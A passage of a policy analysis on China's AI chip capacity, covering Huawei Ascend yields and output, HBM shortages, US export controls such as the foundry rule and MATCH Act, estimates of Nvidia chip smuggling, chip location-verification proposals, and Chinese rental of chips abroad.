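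Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package. A chip on a similar node takes about three months at TSMC. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC could make denser chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, but only by adding more passes. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

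### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Factories measure their success by yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is:

Y = exp(−defect density × area)

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and the yield falls exponentially as the area grows. SMIC does not publish its defect density, but an example from Epoch AI gives a plausible figure. It supposes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 phone chips work, which implies −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

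Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei reduced the logic dies to about 400 square millimetres for the 2026 Ascend 950. The table uses the same defect density and a standard 300 mm wafer for both, and ignores dies lost at the wafer's edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 516 | 361 |
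| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 106 | 19 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 177 | 62 |

Each Ascend needs two dies, so a wafer gives about nine 910Cs or thirty-one 950s. The 950 is slower, counting as about half an H100, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 for the 910C. Even so, a wafer of the smaller 950 dies provides about twice as much computing power. The smaller die would help much less with a mature process. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, yields would be 51 per cent for the larger die and 67 per cent for the smaller one, and the smaller die would increase the working silicon on each wafer by only 30 per cent.

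McGuire also noticed that Huawei's roadmap showed the 950 performing worse than the 910C, and read this as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI similarly explains that many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, which can make large dies well, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

### TSMC's dies and the foundry rule

Huawei obtained its nearly three million TSMC dies through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Sophgo bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If every chip had used two dies, Huawei would have needed 2.6 million. In theory, TSMC could have supplied all of them, so Huawei's shipments in those two years are poor evidence of what SMIC can produce.

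In January 2025 BIS shifted the burden of proof to the factories with its foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A company that makes or packages an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. Companies had to comply from 31 January, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025).

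A factory can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, if an approved packaging company handles the chip, or if the designer is "authorized". According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and must have no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It must also agree to give the factory information about itself, which the factory reports to BIS. After 13 April 2026, authorized status was supposed to last only 180 days from a designer's application for full approval, but BIS (2026) postponed the change a few days before that date.

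Packaging companies were the weak point in the controls, because a Chinese firm could set up a designer in a third country and have its chips cleared through an approved packaging company. The rule of 19 November 2026, better known for its limits on renting chips, narrows this route. According to Morrison Foerster, chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized now have fewer options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using paper companies abroad, and expects Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging firms to suffer too.

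Huawei may have used such routes to get chips other than Ascends. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that it was still using shell companies to get networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC, some made on the more advanced 5 nm process. Any chips TSMC makes for Huawei also leave SMIC more capacity for AI dies.

### Memory as the bottleneck

China can make many more logic dies than it can supply with HBM. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted HBM in December 2024 and widened American jurisdiction over goods made abroad. BIS needed the wider jurisdiction because most HBM comes from South Korea.

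The rule took effect too slowly to prevent stockpiling. BIS announced it on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December, and news of it had circulated for months beforehand. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in that one-month gap, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers brought China's stock to 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips, or two years of production at Huawei's 2025 rate. This supports BIS's earlier argument that advance notice leads to stockpiling.

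The Chinese government also seems to regard memory as the main constraint. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, and Patel and colleagues point out that it did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

China's hopes of replacing Korean memory rest mainly on CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM. When Patel and colleagues wrote, CXMT was not on the Entity List. Expecting to be listed, it had stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it the machines that make the vertical connections through a stack. In August 2025 it was testing samples of HBM3, the type of memory in the H100, according to a Financial Times report cited in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that the capacity CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end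 of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the best.

Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it found more foreign memory. By Epoch AI's estimate, output instead nearly doubled, mostly because Huawei designed a chip that does not need HBM. That chip, the Ascend 950PR, probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity but which is half as fast as the 910C's. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's whole text at once and memory speed matters less. Huawei puts the HBM in the 950DT, which suits the slower work of writing the answer token by token.

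### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate of Huawei's production from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

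The total is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same figure. Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. They rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory.

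Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, which is 3.9 times as many. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Its 5.9 million add up to 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. Huawei's 1.5 million add up to 880,000, or 0.59 each. An average Nvidia chip is therefore 6.6 times as fast as an average Ascend, and the two gaps multiply:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI rounds this to 25. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would still produce less than a sixth of Nvidia's computing power. If its chips were as fast as Nvidia's but it made no more of them than it does now, it would produce about a quarter. Huawei's share is 3.8 per cent, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

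McGuire reached a similar result using a different method. On the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, McGuire estimated that its computing power would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production again.

Huawei's chip compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. The Ascend may therefore be a reasonable purchase for a company that mostly runs finished models for users. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent account for much of it.

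### Linking more chips together

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips, compared with 384 in the CloudMatrix system and 72 in Nvidia's rack.

These numbers measure different things. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, to any other chip in the rack. Epoch AI finds that CloudMatrix can also do this, at less than half the speed per chip, but that the SuperPoD cannot. Huawei arranges the SuperPoD in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

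Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They divide their parameters into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so each chip stores little and the messages between chips are tiny. Other workloads would still send large amounts of data across the crowded links, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well the SuperPoD handles them.

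The systems also use a lot of electricity and chips. CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. Better networking helps Huawei get more out of its chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of them. McGuire calculates that even on generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

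### The outlook to 2030

Huawei's stock of foreign HBM will probably run out in 2026. To see what Huawei could sustain without it, Epoch AI modelled production from Chinese HBM alone, excluding both smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. Huawei would then make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

The reason for the gap changes over those years. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a total gap of roughly 200 times. By 2028, CXMT's expansion shrinks the difference in memory to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips raise the difference in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. More memory helps Huawei less and less unless its processors improve too. Measured by memory speed instead of computing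 power, the 2028 gap is smaller, at about 32 times.

Smuggling HBM would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would have 18 times its 2026 capacity to make HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

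Huawei plans to improve its processors by stacking one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It began with phone chips in 2026 and reports 54 per cent more transistors in the same footprint. The first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made on a far denser process. The main difficulty is yield, because a stack works only if both dies work. At the defect density used above, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but fewer than 2 in 100 of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies would.

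Other forecasts of China's output are higher, at least for logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories, three of them by August 2025. SMIC aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within two years and 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

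In August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a member of Huawei's board, said that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to "largely overcome" the American limits on computing power, according to Geopolitechs. Tao said this while opening a sales festival for Huawei's cloud business and gave no production figures.

These views can be reconciled. China can probably make millions of Ascend dies, as Patel and colleagues argue, but it lacks the memory to turn them into millions of fast chips. But the larger targets for SMIC assume that it can keep buying foreign machines and keep the ones it has running.

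### The MATCH Act

That assumption may not hold if Congress passes the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The bill would require American allies to apply the same equipment controls as the United States, and would apply American law to their companies if they did not. It has support from both parties, and its sponsors include the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chuck Schumer.

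On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate put identical MATCH Act language into their drafts of the annual defence bill (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls. Anyone servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories would need a licence. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years. The drafts also contain a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which now orders the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most powerful AI chips.

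An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), shows how the law could reach a Dutch machine. It covers any foreign product with any controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The text directs officials to look for "chokepoint" equipment and to consider whether China or another country of concern already makes something comparable in high volume. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) gives immersion DUV machines as an example and names CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC as the companies whose factories the bill would cut off.

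The servicing rule may matter most. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do, and they keep staff there full time to calibrate the machines and replace parts. Some experts believe the machines would stop working within a year without this help, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ChinaTalk doubts the effect would be so sudden, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace, but a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply the lasers that DUV machines use up. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to the standard that advanced chips require. China has no good substitute in lithography, however, and ChinaTalk thinks losing ASML's machines could halt advanced chipmaking for some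 years.

The Dutch government objects to the bill because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. ASML argues that a forced ban would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

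### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

ASML's argument is a version of the most common objection to export controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang raised the same objection about AI chips when he said that American policy had "already largely backfired". Both companies lose sales under the controls, so they have a financial interest in making this claim, but there is evidence for it.

Huawei is the best example. It used to design chips and pay TSMC to make them. After the United States cut it off, it began building factories. Patel and colleagues found that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, the fourth-highest of any company in the world. It has also backed a toolmaker, SiCarrier, that copies foreign machines. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies, now pushed towards Huawei's software, could help it improve quickly.

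Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Its government created a national chip fund in 2014 and introduced the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, before the restrictions on Huawei and long before the October 2022 rule. Patel and colleagues compare the policy with China's exclusion of Google, which left room for Chinese internet companies to grow. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also support the defenders' argument.

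This reply is right about the government but less so about companies. Despite official plans, Chinese cloud providers preferred Nvidia, which still had 66 per cent of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, according to an analysts' estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to use Chinese chips, as the government had long wanted. They have almost certainly increased the effort and money that go into Chinese chips.

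Despite these efforts, the controls have done what they were meant to do and kept China's chip output below what it would have been if China could have bought equipment and memory freely. Patel and colleagues estimate that China could make more than 5 million Ascend chips in 2026 with enough HBM, but only about 300,000 without foreign supplies. Huawei has since narrowed that gap by using phone-type memory, though the resulting chip is weaker. Chinese companies also keep buying foreign tools that American rules don't restrict. Machines for bonding stacked dies are mostly uncontrolled, and China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

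The objection is strongest for etching and deposition tools, where Chinese manufacturers were already close behind and would gain customers from a ban, and weakest for lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in its present form, the law will expire at about the same time.

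## Smuggled chips

Chinese companies that cannot buy the American chips they want can also turn to smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is three times as much as all the H20s that Nvidia sold there legally before April 2025, and about three quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It does not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which they can generally do legally.

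### Counting the chips that go missing

Epoch AI made separate estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain and one based on chips sold to buyers in China.

To estimate how many chips are diverted, meaning legally exported and then sent on to a buyer or country not allowed to have them, Epoch AI collected indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine tenths of that computing power comes from two cases. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other involves chips that Nvidia could not find in the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore company (111,000). Most of these allegations have not been proved in court. Epoch AI mentions a plea deal in only one case, that of a company called Hao Global, which involved 1,776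 H100s, about 1 per cent of the chips.

Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The allowance for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most. In its main text, Epoch AI estimates that journalists or investigators have detected 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent. A footnote gives a range of 10 to 60 per cent, with almost the same median. The calculation below uses the wider range.

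Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's typical discount of 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting reduces this to about 150,000, and then:

smuggled total ≈ 150,000 ÷ share detected

| Share detected | Smuggled total (H100-equivalents) |
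|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This simplifies Epoch AI's model, but the results at detection rates of 10 and 80 per cent nearly match the ends of its interval. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its median of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illegal trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

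### Counting the chips on sale in China

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described a single order for 2,000 chips.

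Epoch AI assumes from such reports that China had between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers in the months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20, because the Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in that period. It also adds chips that companies smuggle for their own use. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

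This method doesn't depend on how much smuggling the authorities detect, but it relies heavily on what a few dozen dealers told reporters. Dealers may exaggerate their sales, and the method can count the same chips twice if one dealer sells to another.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips because indictments state specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both estimates have a long tail of high values, which pulls the median up when they are averaged. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods depend on press reports and share five of the smaller cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

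### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives the medians in H100-equivalents. (Medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for both.)

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
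|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 for the two years against Epoch AI's 466,000. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models and about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. The similar totals are only limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS would therefore affect all three estimates.

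SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses different evidence and reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling double that, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's interval but well above its median. The H100 equivalent would be higher if many of the chips were newer, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Timing may explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate, since the SemiAnalysis figure dates from late 2026.

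Nanos and colleagues take their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is counted as an export to Malaysia by Taiwan and as an import from Taiwan by China. The gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but Nanos and colleagues argue that many are AI servers, because those linked to Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

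They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 220,000 chips. If each chip needed two kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the amount that SemiAnalysis claims. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes, for which SemiAnalysis relies on private sources and data that it sells to subscribers. The trade statistics are good evidence that large numbers of expensive servers reach China through Southeast Asia, but they do not identify the chips inside.

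### Megaspeed

Even in the best-known case, that of Megaspeed, it is difficult to establish what happened to the chips. The company began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Grunewald. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that it also shipped some to China.

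In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

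If Nvidia's later count is right, Epoch AI's estimate is too high. Without Megaspeed, the simplified calculation above gives about 430,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 25 per cent, down from 600,000. But another allegation suggests the estimate may be too low. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information that she had helped to arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald notes that these chips may partly overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If they were shipped before 2026 and none were included in Epoch AI's cases, the 157,000 chips on its list would be at most two fifths of the total smuggled.

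American officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. On 8 November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, after he admitted to an affair with her. He resigned within days. On 23 November Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him, less than a week after its chair told investors it did not intend to. The board said it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that he posed no security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump said he had convinced the board. Citing the attorney general, he also said officials had nothing to show that Jensen Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia's internal investigation continues. The affair raised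 doubts about how closely Nvidia had watched a major customer, but it is not evidence that the customer's chips went to China.

Also on 23 November, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Reuters. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

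McGuire doubted that the listing would stop sales of chips made outside the United States, because BIS had omitted the footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its general rules on advanced chips already cover those chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). By 1 December the government had announced no charges against Megaspeed, and no court filings were public (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

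### Supermicro and other cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and several employees with smuggling AI servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment states explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China, all in April and May 2025.

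Press reports identify the front company as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the prosecutors' claim that the company could not have used the servers itself, but the charges are still unproven.

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

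Evidence about who ends up using smuggled chips is rarer. According to Chinese financing filings that Bloomberg reported in November 2026, Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese laboratory that develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The filings describe the owner as a drone distributor that bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, though neither company has an obvious need for them. Moonshot disputes the filings.

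### Why enforcement is difficult

BIS is a small agency for this work. Its budget for all export controls was about $191 million in the 2024 financial year, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. After an officer checks a data centre, the owner may resell the chips to a company in another country, where BIS needs the local government's cooperation to investigate. If BIS lists a company, the owners can still buy through another, at least until officials connect the two.

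The Trump administration says its enforcement is working. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office, for allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. They also said that the Commerce Department's export-control penalties had risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration.

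The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS took another 17 months to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, a delay that a shortage of inspectors cannot explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that other departments had pushed for the listing and "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. Singapore, which asked Washington for help in September 2025, said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. More money for BIS would pay for more inspections, but the administration might still be unwilling to act on the results while it is negotiating with Beijing.

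### Chips that report their location

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them.

One such mechanism measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

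maximum distance ≈ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, and a chip that does not respond may be in China or merely switched off. An inspector would still have to find out which, but could start with the chips that do not respond.

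Nvidia has opposed building remote controls into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and "kill switches" would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country a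 chip was in, which makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to sustain. The security objection is more serious, but it applies mainly to kill switches, and a location check does not need the power to turn a chip off. It would still add code that Nvidia would have to protect, and it might make some foreign customers trust the chips less.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to location signals at all. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among options that include location signals, inspections and statements from the companies, and would give it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an owner could move evidence before the inspectors came. If Commerce chose only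 inspections or company statements, the law would add little to the checks that left Megaspeed's chips in dispute.

The bill's prospects improved after the Nvidia scandal. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December House Republicans released a defence bill that included the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week.

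## Renting American chips in data centres outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's newest chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and train its models on them remotely, in most cases without breaking American law. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Chinese companies were probably renting about 670,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for large rentals of this kind.

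### Why renting was legal

A company that rents a chip over a network receives only the results of the chip's calculations. The chip stays where it is, so no controlled item crosses a border. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its regulations, and it took the same position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

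BIS kept this interpretation when it restricted AI chips in 2022 and 2023. Whether a sale needed a licence depended mainly on where the chip was going and who was buying it. ByteDance needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, which BIS would normally have refused. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them all to ByteDance. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer's model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

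Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that the American cloud companies Google and Microsoft also rented Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese customers.

Tom's Hardware points out that customers who rent chips may have to share capacity with others and wait for the owner to install new equipment. Renting also exposes them to changes in American policy, because the owner can cut off their access immediately, whereas the American government cannot switch off smuggled chips. Chinese developers accepted these risks because renting gave them chips that they could not legally buy. By early 2026 they were negotiating for access to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

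### The data centres that served Chinese companies

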